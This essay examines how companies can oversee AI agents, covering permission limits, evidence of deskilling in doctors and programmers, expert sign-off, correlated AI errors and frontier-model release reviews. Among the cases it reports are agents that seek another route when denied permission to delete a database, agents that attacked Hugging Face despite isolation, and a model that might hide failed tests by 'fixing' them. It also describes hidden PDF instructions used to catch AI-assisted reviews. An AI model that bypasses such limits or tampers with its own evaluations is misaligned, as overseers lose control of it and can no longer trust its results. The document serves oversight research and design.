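Amazon's alternative has several layers. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of privileges, and narrower permissions depend on the task and what the user wants from it. Every agent has its own identity, so the log records when an agent acted on a user's behalf instead of attributing the action to the user. Whoever deployed an agent remains responsible if it causes an outage.

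The argument for limits is strong because they hold however tired the reviewer is. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early in one. An agent without permission to delete the customer database can't delete it, however many times it tries. Limits also cap the damage when everything else fails, and rollback, the ability to restore an earlier version, makes many of the remaining mistakes easy to undo. People can then focus on the few decisions that deserve their attention. Claude Code's users already behave as if they prefer this, since they reject plans far more often than individual actions. The tool's automatic mode now replaces most permission prompts with an automated check.

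But somebody has to set the limits, and a mistake there affects every action that follows. If a team lets an agent issue refunds of up to £500 when it meant £50, the agent will issue refunds between those amounts without asking anyone. Brandwine's argument relies on normalisation of deviance, in which a shortcut becomes normal because nothing bad happens when people take it. The same can happen to permissions. According to The Next Web, employees want agents with broad access while security teams want narrow permissions. Each time a team widens an agent's access without trouble, the next request will seem more reasonable. Reviewing limits is still easier than approving commands, because there are fewer limits to review and nobody has to decide within seconds. A company could also test its reviewers by planting an excessive permission in a request and seeing whether anyone objects.

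Agents may also find ways around limits. Brandwine describes an agent that has to upgrade a database and decides to delete and recreate it. If it finds that it lacks permission to delete the database, it looks for another way to get the same result. He reports that agents behave much better when they are also told why the action would be harmful, but he gives no figures. The Next Web notes that none of Amazon's measures is foolproof. Isolation also failed to contain the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI then depended on its staff to recognise the warnings.

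Rollback can restore a deleted table, but it cannot recall an email, a payment or a leaked password. It also helps only after someone notices a problem, and a refund error that passes every test may go unnoticed for months. Limits and rollback can therefore replace many approvals of single actions, but they are much less able to replace the review of finished work, because an agent can stay within its limits and still get the work wrong.

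Companies will be tempted to give that review to an automated checker too. How much protection this adds depends on whether the checker misses the same faults as the reviewers and the agent. The team can use planted faults to measure the overlap with reviewers. Suppose it gives its 50 planted faults to both the reviewers and an AI checker, and the reviewers miss 20 while the checker misses 15. If their misses were unrelated, about 6 faults would get past both (50 × 0.4 × 0.3). If 12 do, most of the faults the checker misses are ones people miss too, and the team should look at those 12 before it decides which reviews to hand over. To compare the checker with the agent, the team can collect faults the agent made in its actual work and count how many the checker lets through.

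## Whether experts keep the skill to judge without AI

A company can plant faults and restrict what its agents may do, but its reviewers still have to be able to recognise a fault. Bainbridge expected people to lose that ability if they only monitored a machine, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that overseeing AI agents can wear the overseer down.

Discussions of deskilling often group together people with different problems. An engineer who wrote payment code by hand for ten years may get worse at judging it once agents write it. A graduate who has used agents since her first day at work may never learn to judge it. Another engineer may be able to work without AI but refuse to. Regular practice might help the experienced engineer, and the graduate needs training, but the engineer who refuses may only want more time or money.

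### Polish doctors before and after AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. Each clinic switched it on or off depending on the date, so doctors still worked without it on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the colonoscopies doctors did without AI in the three months or so before the system arrived with those they did without it in the three months after.

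Before the AI system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent), a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience, so if AI caused the fall, long experience did not prevent it.

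But Poland also suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the clinics free to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. A busier doctor may withdraw the camera faster and see less. The result held after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for haste because they had no record of how long the inspections took. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation as another possible explanation, and its search found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

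The results on days with AI are also hard to interpret. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients with AI and 22.4 per cent without it in the same months, compared with 28.4 per cent before AI was introduced. These figures fit two explanations. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that exposure to AI made the doctors' unaided work worse, which would make AI look more helpful than it is. Alternatively, the heavier workload may have lowered detection on all days, with AI making up about half of the loss.

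About two thirds of the fall came from the five women among the 19 doctors, whose detection rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent. Budzyń and colleagues also found larger falls at the clinics that had started with the highest rates, and they acknowledge this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by ones closer to the average.

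Even if AI did cause the fall, three months seems too short for someone with 28 years' experience to forget what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues assume that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without AI. That is closer to complacency than to lost skill, and it might go away quickly.

### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

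| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors who had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors still used it on other days, so the Polish effect could be real but temporary.

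The Norwegian result is reassuring but does not rule out some loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends to a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent. They did no better with AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose anything. The less experienced doctors reached the last phase about 17 months after the first, on average, and ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a loss. The study did not count growths under 5 millimetres. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per patient hardly changed, so the adenomas doctors missed there may have been mostly small.

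In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied 53 doctors at a single Japanese centre over three years. This study is closer to the Polish arrangement, because the doctors worked both with and without AI during the same period. Their detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before AI arrived kept improving in their unaided work, while the others showed no significant change.

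The patients in the rooms without AI may have differed from those in the rooms with it. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, among equal numbers of patients. The cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, so AI is unlikely to have made doctors overlook them. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers attribute the gap to chance or unmeasured differences between the patients. They add that studies of deskilling in colonoscopy vary too much in method to allow definite conclusions, which seems fair. The Polish study gives a reason to keep testing doctors without AI, but it does not establish that experts lose skill within months.

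### What pilots forget

Airlines have worried about automation eroding skills for much longer than hospitals have. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

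If software engineers are similar, one who goes back to writing code by hand after three years might still type it fluently but struggle to work out what happens when a refund arrives before the original charge. Reviewing depends almost entirely on that kind of thinking. But the experiment tested the pilots only once, so it cannot show how good they were before they got used to automation.

US rules require airline pilots to have made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions are suitable. In the same year it adopted a rule that requires simulator practice in flying by hand at low speed and with unreliable airspeed readings. The FAA adopted that rule after fatal accidents in which crews mishandled a stall, including the 2009 Colgan Air crash near Buffalo, without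 waiting for a measurement of how fast skills fade.

A software company could copy the practice quota for pilots, but that quota, three landings every 90 days, mostly exercises the hand skills that Casner and colleagues found intact. A reviewer who writes three small functions a quarter might meet a similar quota without practising the difficult part of her job. Airline pilots must also pass regular flying checks, often in a simulator, which can reveal a decline that a quota misses. Few software engineers face a comparable test after being hired.

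### Learning a new library with and without AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people acquire a new skill when AI helps them with the work. They had 52 programmers complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once that none of them had used before. They randomly assigned who got an AI assistant, and everyone could search the web. The programmers then took a quiz without AI on finding errors, reading code and understanding how Trio works.

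The AI group averaged about 50 per cent on the quiz. The average without AI was about 65 per cent according to The Decoder and 67 per cent according to InfoQ (2026). Shen and Tamkin describe the difference as 17 per cent, but the gap was 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer needs most. The AI group was not significantly faster, but everyone in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

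The people without AI probably learned partly by getting stuck. They ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group. Many of their errors came from misunderstanding the Trio library, so they had to work out what it was doing before they could continue.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 members of the AI group into six patterns of use.

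| Way of using AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over all the writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
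| Repeatedly had AI find or check errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The seven people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI and took no longer. This is encouraging, but participants chose how to use the assistant, so curious or capable people may have asked more questions and would perhaps have scored well anyway. The groups are also small, and the best score in the table comes from two people. Shen and Tamkin would need to assign people to the patterns at random to show that asking for explanations protects learning.

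More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although InfoQ calls them mostly junior. They were beginners only in Trio, so the result applies to experienced engineers learning a new library as well as to graduates. The study covered about an hour of learning, and the gap on a quiz taken straight after the task might shrink or grow over months of work. The assistant was an older chatbot that participants had to ask for help. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to harm learning more, because agents leave people less to do.

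Experiments outside programming also suggest that how much people learn depends on whether they do the work themselves. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with about a thousand high-school students. Access to a GPT-4 tutor raised their scores on maths practice by 48 per cent but lowered their scores on a later exam, taken without AI, by 17 per cent. In another trial, 968 people practised empathic communication themselves while AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures.

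Weaker evidence from trainee doctors points the other way. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI later did better than those who trained conventionally, but this retrospective study included only six doctors. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combines five randomised trials and finds that AI helps trainees while they use it. It identifies trainees' later performance without AI as the priority for future research.

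### Developers who do not want to work without AI

METR (2026) encountered the problem of willingness while measuring how AI affects the time developers take to complete tasks. In early 2025, it had found that experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. It started a second study that August with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. They submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for.

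By February 2026, METR considered the results unreliable. More developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50 per cent said they were not submitting some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed. Another avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

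METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it says this probably contributed. A developer who earns more than $50 an hour elsewhere loses money on every extra hour when a task takes 18 hours longer without AI. METR still thinks the main reason was that developers expected AI to help them more than it used to. It could have separated the two effects by offering randomly chosen developers the old rate.

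None of this shows that the developers had become unable to work without AI. An accountant may refuse to add up a ledger by hand and still know how to do it. The study also concerned writing code, not reviewing it. Reading a change without AI might take a reviewer 10 extra minutes instead of 18 hours, so developers who refuse to write code without AI might well agree to review it that way.

Unwillingness to work without AI still matters to a company that wants unaided judgement, because people can agree to do so and then use AI anyway. In a pilot of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35 per cent of the group without AI used it against the rules. Explicit warnings reduced this only to about 25 per cent, so the researchers moved to another platform, where they could check screen recordings. The participants were paid strangers with little reason to care about the result, so a company's own staff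 may behave better, but a reviewer with eleven changes waiting has a stronger reason to cheat.

Someone who refuses for long enough to do difficult tasks without AI can become unable to do them, because they get no practice at the kind of work that Casner's pilots found hard. METR's account covers only a few months and includes no test of skill, so it cannot show whether this is happening.

### Whether qualified reviewers are becoming scarce

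Reviewers can become scarce even if nobody loses any skill. The best evidence of a shortage so far concerns reviewers' time. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew much faster than the number of reviewers.

The evidence about ability is thinner. Colonoscopy studies disagree about whether experts lose skill, and the loss that one study found has several other possible explanations. Shen and Tamkin give stronger evidence that people learn less when AI does the work for them, at least over an hour. If that also holds over a career, the number of qualified reviewers would fall slowly as experienced people leave. In a hypothetical industry with 100 qualified reviewers, 5 per cent leave each year and five newcomers normally replace them. If only half of the newcomers now reach the old standard, about 80 qualified reviewers remain after ten years. A company might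 not notice for a long time, because it would still rely mostly on people who trained before AI for difficult reviews. Good training for newcomers could prevent the decline.

None of these studies measured reviewing, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. They measured how often doctors find growths, how well pilots fly, what programmers remember about a library, and whether developers will write code unaided. Someone may write code more slowly than she used to and still be good at spotting faults in it. She may even get better at spotting them if she reviews agents' work all day, because she sees more faulty code than she would have written herself.

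A company that already plants faults to check its reviewers could test whether they keep the skill to judge without AI by having the same people review a set of planted faults without it every year. If they caught 60 of 100 faults in 2027 and 45 of 100 in 2030, their detection rate would have fallen by 15 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 29 points. The sets would have to be equally difficult and contain only faults the reviewers had not seen before. To learn whether practice prevents the loss, the company could randomly assign half of the reviewers to write code by hand one day a week, and compare the two halves after three years.

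## Requiring sign-off by an expert who does not depend on AI

A company could use an annual test without AI to identify which of its reviewers can still judge an agent's work unaided. Requiring a domain expert who does not depend on AI to sign off on deployment, as proposed, would give such people a veto. "Does not depend on AI" could mean at least four things, which differ a lot in cost and in whether anyone could enforce them.

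### Four readings of the requirement

| The expert... | Main benefit | Main cost | How a company could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| never uses AI | Skills and habits that AI has not changed | Very few candidates | It can't see what people do at home |
| does not use AI in this review | A judgement free of AI advice on this item | Slower reviews, and some changes too large to read | A computer without AI tools, or a supervised room |
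| judges before seeing AI output | A first opinion that AI has not anchored | A few minutes per review | Software that hides AI output until she records her view |
| could do the work unaided | Someone able to recognise a fault | Time for practice and tests | Regular tests without AI |

Requiring an expert who never uses AI is the hardest of these to defend. In Dissanayake's study, programmers skilled in Python caught more defects, while experience with agents made no clear difference, so there is little reason to think that people who avoid AI review better. Few such experts would be available, given that METR had trouble finding developers who would do even half their work without AI. They would also be exposed to AI indirectly, through search results, a colleague's notes or the description an agent wrote for its own pull request.

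An AI-free review only requires the reviewer to work without AI assistance while judging one item. She might read a change to payment code on a computer that has no AI assistant and hides the agent's description and any automated comments. The agent can still mislead her through the code. For example, a function called "apply_refunds" could lead her to assume that refunds have been handled when they haven't.

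The company loses less if the expert judges before seeing the automated review, the pre-commitment that Mitchell and colleagues recommend, because it keeps whatever the AI system catches. It also gets two separate lists of faults, which it can use to estimate how many both reviewers missed. Suppose the expert finds 12 faults, the automated reviewer finds 15, and 9 appear on both lists. The automated reviewer found three quarters of the faults on the expert's list. If it also found three quarters of all faults, there were about 20. Together they found 18, so they missed about 2. The company can't make this estimate if it shows the expert the automated review first, and the estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same faults.

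Testing whether experts can work without AI is a sensible way to decide who may sign off, but it doesn't ensure that they review each change independently. An expert who passed the test in January could still skim a change in June or paste it into a chatbot.

### Checking a promise not to use AI

ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, tested whether reviewers keep a promise not to use AI. It banned AI for some reviewers and allowed others limited use, and nobody who strongly preferred to use AI came under the ban. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers hid an instruction in the PDF of every submitted paper, where an AI model would read it but a person would not see it. The instruction was to include two particular phrases in the review, which the organisers drew at random from a list of 170,000.

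They found that 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI had used it in 795 reviews, about 1 per cent of all reviews at the conference. The true number must be higher, because the method mainly catches people who give a model the whole PDF and copy its answer, and it was public for almost the entire review period. The rate among reviewers under the ban was also higher than 1 per cent, since that figure is a share of all reviews, including those by people who were allowed to use AI.

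The organisers could partly enforce the ban because they controlled the document and could penalise reviewers who broke the rule. They rejected 497 papers submitted by those reviewers. A company can go further by providing a room and a computer with no access to AI. This is practical for a few dozen important reviews a week, but the company can't block AI for every review done at an engineer's desk, where the engineer also has a phone.

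Other organisations avoid the problem by permitting AI. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, requires reviewers to disclose AI use and holds them responsible for what the model writes. rOpenSci's *Software Review in the Era of AI* lets volunteers who review scientific software use AI as long as every review reflects their own judgement. These rules make reviewers accountable, but a reviewer who follows them can still miss what her AI system missed.

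### What independence is worth

The main argument for keeping AI out of a review is that the reviewer's misses should then have less to do with the author's. Suppose that an author overlooks 30 per cent of the faults in a change and a reviewer would also overlook 30 per cent. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent. If the misses are correlated, the share that both miss is

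p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is the miss rate of each and ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when both always miss the same faults. At ρ = 0.5, both miss 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 19.5 per cent, more than twice as many.

The reviewer's contribution is the share of faults the author misses minus the share both miss, or p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). For every 100 faults, she catches 21 that the author missed if ρ is 0, but only 10.5 if ρ is 0.5. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves her contribution, whatever the miss rate.

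A weaker reviewer can be more useful than a stronger one if her misses are independent of the author's. The correlated reviewer in this example misses 19.5 of the 30 faults that the author missed, or 65 per cent. An independent expert would do just as well if she missed 65 per cent of all faults.

Human reviewers are not fully independent either. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs often failed on the same inputs, partly because the programmers had interpreted an ambiguous specification in the same way. An expert who reads the same vague request as the agent may make the same mistake. Still, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites Hatton's finding that several versions of a program can improve reliability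 even when their faults overlap. The proposal requires only that an expert and an AI author share fewer mistakes than two AI systems would.

### Do AI systems miss the same things?

Nogueira and colleagues had twelve AI models write programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed on the same tests far more often than they would have by chance. When the researchers combined five programs and took the majority answer, average reliability rose from 0.88 to 0.91. Voting achieved 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30 per cent when one model had written all the programs. Some of the shared failures probably come from tests that are difficult for anyone, though the researchers separated ordinary tests from edge cases to reduce this effect.

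Models also tend to give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option about 60 per cent of the time, whereas chance would produce a match a third of the time. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so better models may not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but their majority vote scored only 84.3 per cent. The best single model scored 90.5 per cent.

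These percentages can't replace ρ in the formula because they include only questions that both models got wrong, whereas ρ also depends on how often one is right when the other is wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports that the forecasting errors of three older models had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. This isn't a direct estimate of ρ either, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50 per cent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular misconception.

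*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports an experiment that is closer to code review. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items, including code and tutorials, each with five planted errors. One review by the same model in a fresh session and one by a top model from another company together found 56.7 per cent of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7 per cent. The gain may come from using a better reviewer, because the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model. A lightweight model from another company did no better than the original one. Song excluded one set of reviews because its origin was uncertain.

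The proposal assumes that a person and an AI author overlook different faults, which none of this research shows. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that AI reviewers share AI authors' errors, but notes that none of the papers it cites tested an AI author followed by an AI reviewer under the conditions it describes. A company could run the missing test by collecting real faults made by its agents, giving them to experts working without AI and to an automated reviewer, and seeing which found more of the faults that the agents' own checks had missed.

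*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues instead that coding agents will replace human inspection. It concedes that an author and reviewer from the same model family may have the same blind spots, and proposes using several different reviewers that must all agree before a change goes ahead. This is safer than a majority vote because a single objection is enough to stop a faulty change, but it also stops more sound changes. If each of five reviewers wrongly objected to 5 per cent of sound changes, and their false alarms were unrelated, together they would stop 23 per cent. Someone would then have to decide which objections were right.

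### When the reviewer asks AI for help

A human reviewer who consults an AI system can take over its mistakes, as the breast-screening readers seem to have done when the software missed a cancer. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Bennouna, 2026) models one way this happens. A worker forms her own view and then receives a recommendation that relies partly on the same evidence. If she doesn't notice the overlap, she counts that evidence twice. For example, if she reads an agent's reassuring description of a change, and an AI reviewer then approves the change based on the same description, she feels twice as sure even though she has learned little. In the model, a more capable AI system can make such a worker less accurate. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly concludes that when the overlap is high, it is better to let either the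 person or the AI system decide alone.

The data give less support to a ban. In ChatBench, a dataset of people answering questions with a chatbot's help, Bennouna found that assistance raised accuracy by 21 percentage points. People gave the chatbot's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, so their main problem was too little trust. Spiro also found no clear sign that human forecasts had moved towards the models' errors after ChatGPT appeared. That test was weak, with only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and the forecasters were unusually skilled.

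A reviewer who sees the AI system's findings before forming her own judgement risks losing her independence, but if she never sees them, she loses the help they offer. She can mostly avoid both problems by judging first and then reading the findings, provided that she takes her first judgement seriously.

### How many experts it would take

Suppose a company's agents produce 500 changes a week and an expert needs 30 minutes to review each one without AI. The reviews would take 250 hours a week, so if each expert can spend 20 hours a week on careful review, the company needs 12.5 experts. Few companies have that many people who understand the payment system, and they probably also want those people most for designing the next one.

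If experts review only the riskiest 5 per cent of changes, they have 25 a week. They can spend two hours on each, for a total of 50 hours, which requires 2.5 experts. Many companies can afford this, but it leaves 475 changes to ordinary review. If 25 of the 500 changes contain a fault, and 8 of those are among the riskiest 25, experts who catch 80 per cent will find about 6. This is worthwhile if those faults would have done serious damage. A company should therefore rank changes by how much harm a fault could do as well as how likely a fault is.

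These numbers also depend on the volume of changes staying constant. If it triples, as it did at the company He and colleagues studied, the same 2.5 experts can review less than 2 per cent of changes. Managers might then shorten each review from two hours to 40 minutes, which would keep nominal coverage at 5 per cent.

Some changes are too large for an expert to review without AI. If she can carefully read 300 lines an hour, a 10,000-line change would take her 33 hours, more than a week and a half of her review time, and by the end she might have forgotten the beginning. The company has to make agents deliver sensitive work in smaller, complete pieces, or accept that nobody will check it unaided. For the same reason, an expert can't sign off on a whole new system by reading all of it in the week before launch, so she has to review its critical parts while the agents are building them.

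### Cervical smears and mammograms

Cytotechnologists look for abnormal cells on Pap test slides. The job is rather like code review, in that most items are sound and a few are dangerous. US federal rules allow them to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, however many laboratories they work for. Over an eight-hour day, that is just under five minutes per slide. A supervisor must set each person's limit within that maximum, based on performance, and reassess it at least every six months.

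The supervisor gets part of the evidence from rescreening. Another qualified person must re-examine at least 10 per cent of the gynaecological cases that screeners judged negative, which the laboratory selects at random. This catches few of the missed cases. If 1,000 negative cases include 10 that a screener missed, a sample of 100 will contain only one of them on average. Rescreening is more useful for tying how much work a person may do to how well she does it, which software companies rarely attempt.

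Inspectors can enforce these rules because slides are easy to count. Laboratories must record the number of slides each person examines and the hours they spend, and inspectors cite laboratories that don't set individual limits or don't reduce them for shorter days. Pull requests vary much more than slides, so a company that copied the rule would do better to limit hours or lines of code than the number of pull requests.

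People still disagree about the right limit. The Wadsworth Center (2026), New York State's public health laboratory, has proposed revisions to the state's standards that include a limit of 80 gynaecological slides. In a comment to a federal advisory committee, Roberson (2012) pointed out that the 100-slide rule dates from before automated screening. Machines can now direct a screener to selected parts of a slide, and according to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, reviewing only those parts counts as half a slide. If the screener sees something abnormal and examines the whole slide, it counts as one and a half. A screener could therefore do up to 200 partial reviews a day, at under two and a half minutes each. Gill (2012), in *Automated Cytology Workload*, thought that almost any lower limit would be an improvement but that changing the numbers was not enough. An AI-assisted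 code review would also need to count as some fraction of a full review, and somebody would have to measure that fraction.

In double reading, two people assess each mammogram. The software can hide the first reader's opinion from the second and withhold the result until both have recorded one, so the second opinion does not depend on a promise to work independently. Code-review tools could hide automated comments in the same way, though neither system can measure how carefully a reader looked. Double reading is also expensive, and the MASAI trial did without it for most examinations.

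### Engineers who seal their plans

In the United States, many building plans need the seal of a licensed professional engineer, who has usually passed exams and worked for years under supervision. Engineers may seal only work that they did themselves or closely supervised, and sealing it makes them personally responsible for it. After two walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed in 1981 and killed 114 people, Missouri revoked the licences of two engineers responsible for the design.

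The sign-off requirement is enforceable because a building department can refuse plans that have no engineer's seal, and a licensing board can end the career of an engineer who misuses one. Neither check shows whether the engineer studied the plans. Some engineers seal work they have barely seen, and a board may find out only after a complaint or a collapse.

The engineer's seal is a precedent for only part of the proposal. The law lets engineers use software for their calculations but holds them responsible for the result. The seal is closest to a requirement that the expert be able to do the work unaided. Most software engineers have no licence to lose, but a company could keep its own list of people who may sign off on payment code and remove anyone who signs without reading it.

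### Open-source rules on AI-assisted changes

Volunteer projects have had to write rules for AI-assisted code that they can't enforce through professional licences or salaries. In 2026, five teams in the Rust programming language project adopted a policy for its main repository, which contains the compiler. Nelson (2026) reports in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* that the repository had 1,281 open pull requests at the time, and that more people wanted to write code than to review it.

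The Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy* requires an author to disclose that AI created a change and to find a reviewer who has agreed beforehand to look at it. The author and reviewer must both commit to fully understanding the code. An AI review can advise but can't replace a human one. If AI created more than half of the changes merged in a six-week window, the project stops merging new AI-created changes for at least ten days, and until the share falls below half. This is the kind of volume limit that the staffing arithmetic calls for, although it caps the proportion of AI-created changes, not the number per reviewer.

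The Rust Project's *Reviewing with LLMs* advises reviewers not to rely on the model that wrote a change as its only reviewer. It also suggests keeping AI-written code entirely out of parts of the compiler "where wrong code does not look wrong". That criterion would also be a good way to choose which changes need an expert's sign-off.

Maintainers can easily check some of these rules by counting labelled changes or seeing whether a reviewer volunteered, and they can close a pull request that doesn't comply. They can't see whether anyone understood the code. The Rust Project acknowledges that many of its clauses are unenforceable, and says it wants to remove plausible deniability. Someone who hides AI use has to lie about it, and lying can lead to a ban. A company could similarly ask an expert to sign a statement that she reached her verdict without AI. She could still cheat, but she couldn't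 later claim to have misunderstood the rule.

LLVM, a project that develops tools for building compilers, puts the main duty on the contributor, who must read everything her AI tools produced before asking anyone else to review it and be able to answer questions about it. Agents may not post without human approval. Maintainers can label a contribution "extractive" if it takes more effort to review than it is worth, and moderators can lock the discussion. LLVM adopted the policy after an increase in AI-assisted nuisance contributions during 2025, according to LLVM's *[docs] Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*.

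A reviewer can test a contributor's understanding by asking a question, but the contributor can pass it to a chatbot and paste back the answer. Nelson complains that this already happens in Rust. A ten-minute conversation would be harder to fake. In the discussion of LLVM's draft, *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, one participant observed that companies can fire people who misuse AI, while an open project has to deal with the general public. But company reviewers may find it harder than volunteers do to refuse a change.

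### Who signs off on a frontier model

AI laboratories face a harder version of the problem when they release a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. Anthropic described its process for Claude Opus 4.6 in the model's system card, a document about its testing published in February 2026. Specialist teams tested the model for dangerous abilities in biology, hacking and AI research, and a separate internal team criticised their report. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then decided which safety standard applied. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

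Both arrangements identify people who are answerable for the decision. But those people work for companies that benefit from a release, so they aren't independent of the companies' interests, even if they don't depend on AI.

In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic also acknowledges that its staff depended on AI, using the model extensively to debug the tools that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. The company warns that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, could influence the tests meant to measure it, and that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

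Anthropic judged that this was not a significant risk for Opus 4.6, because it considered such goals unlikely in models trained by its usual methods and had found no evidence of them. The second reason is partly circular, because the model may have helped repair some of the tools used to look for that evidence. Even without bad intentions, a model could mistake a failed test for a software bug and hide a real result by "fixing" it, and a hurried engineer could accept the fix.

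People made the most difficult judgement, which was whether Opus 4.6 posed the next level of risk from automated AI research. The model had roughly reached the scores Anthropic had set for ruling out that level, so the tests could no longer be used to rule it out. Anthropic relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher with existing or near-future tools. Asking experts was reasonable, but they all worked for the company whose product they were judging.

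Outside evaluators can supply some of the missing independence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR drew partly on Anthropic's documents, but it also used its own measurement of how long a task the model can complete and preliminary results from tests it had not released. These measurements add more independence than a second reading of Anthropic's report would, because a mistake in Anthropic's tools would not affect them. However, METR's review dates from March 2026, after Anthropic had released the model, so it did not serve as a checkpoint on that release.

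The policy analyst Peter Wildeford called for outside evaluators "with real authority" in response to the system card (quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*). That would mean access before release, enough time to run their own tests, and the power to delay the release. Outside evaluators may also depend on AI, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did.

An expert without AI could still do a smaller but important review. She could read the code of the few tests that determine the safety standard, check a random sample of results by hand, and run the tests on a model already known to have the dangerous ability. If the tests fail to detect that ability, they are flawed. This review might take weeks instead of days, but she would not have to read everything the model had produced.

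### A version that could work

The most workable version combines two of the readings. The company tests who can judge a particular kind of work without AI, and only those people may sign off on it. For a small set of high-risk changes, the expert records her verdict on a computer without AI access before she sees any AI review. She then reads the automated findings and approves the change or sends it back.

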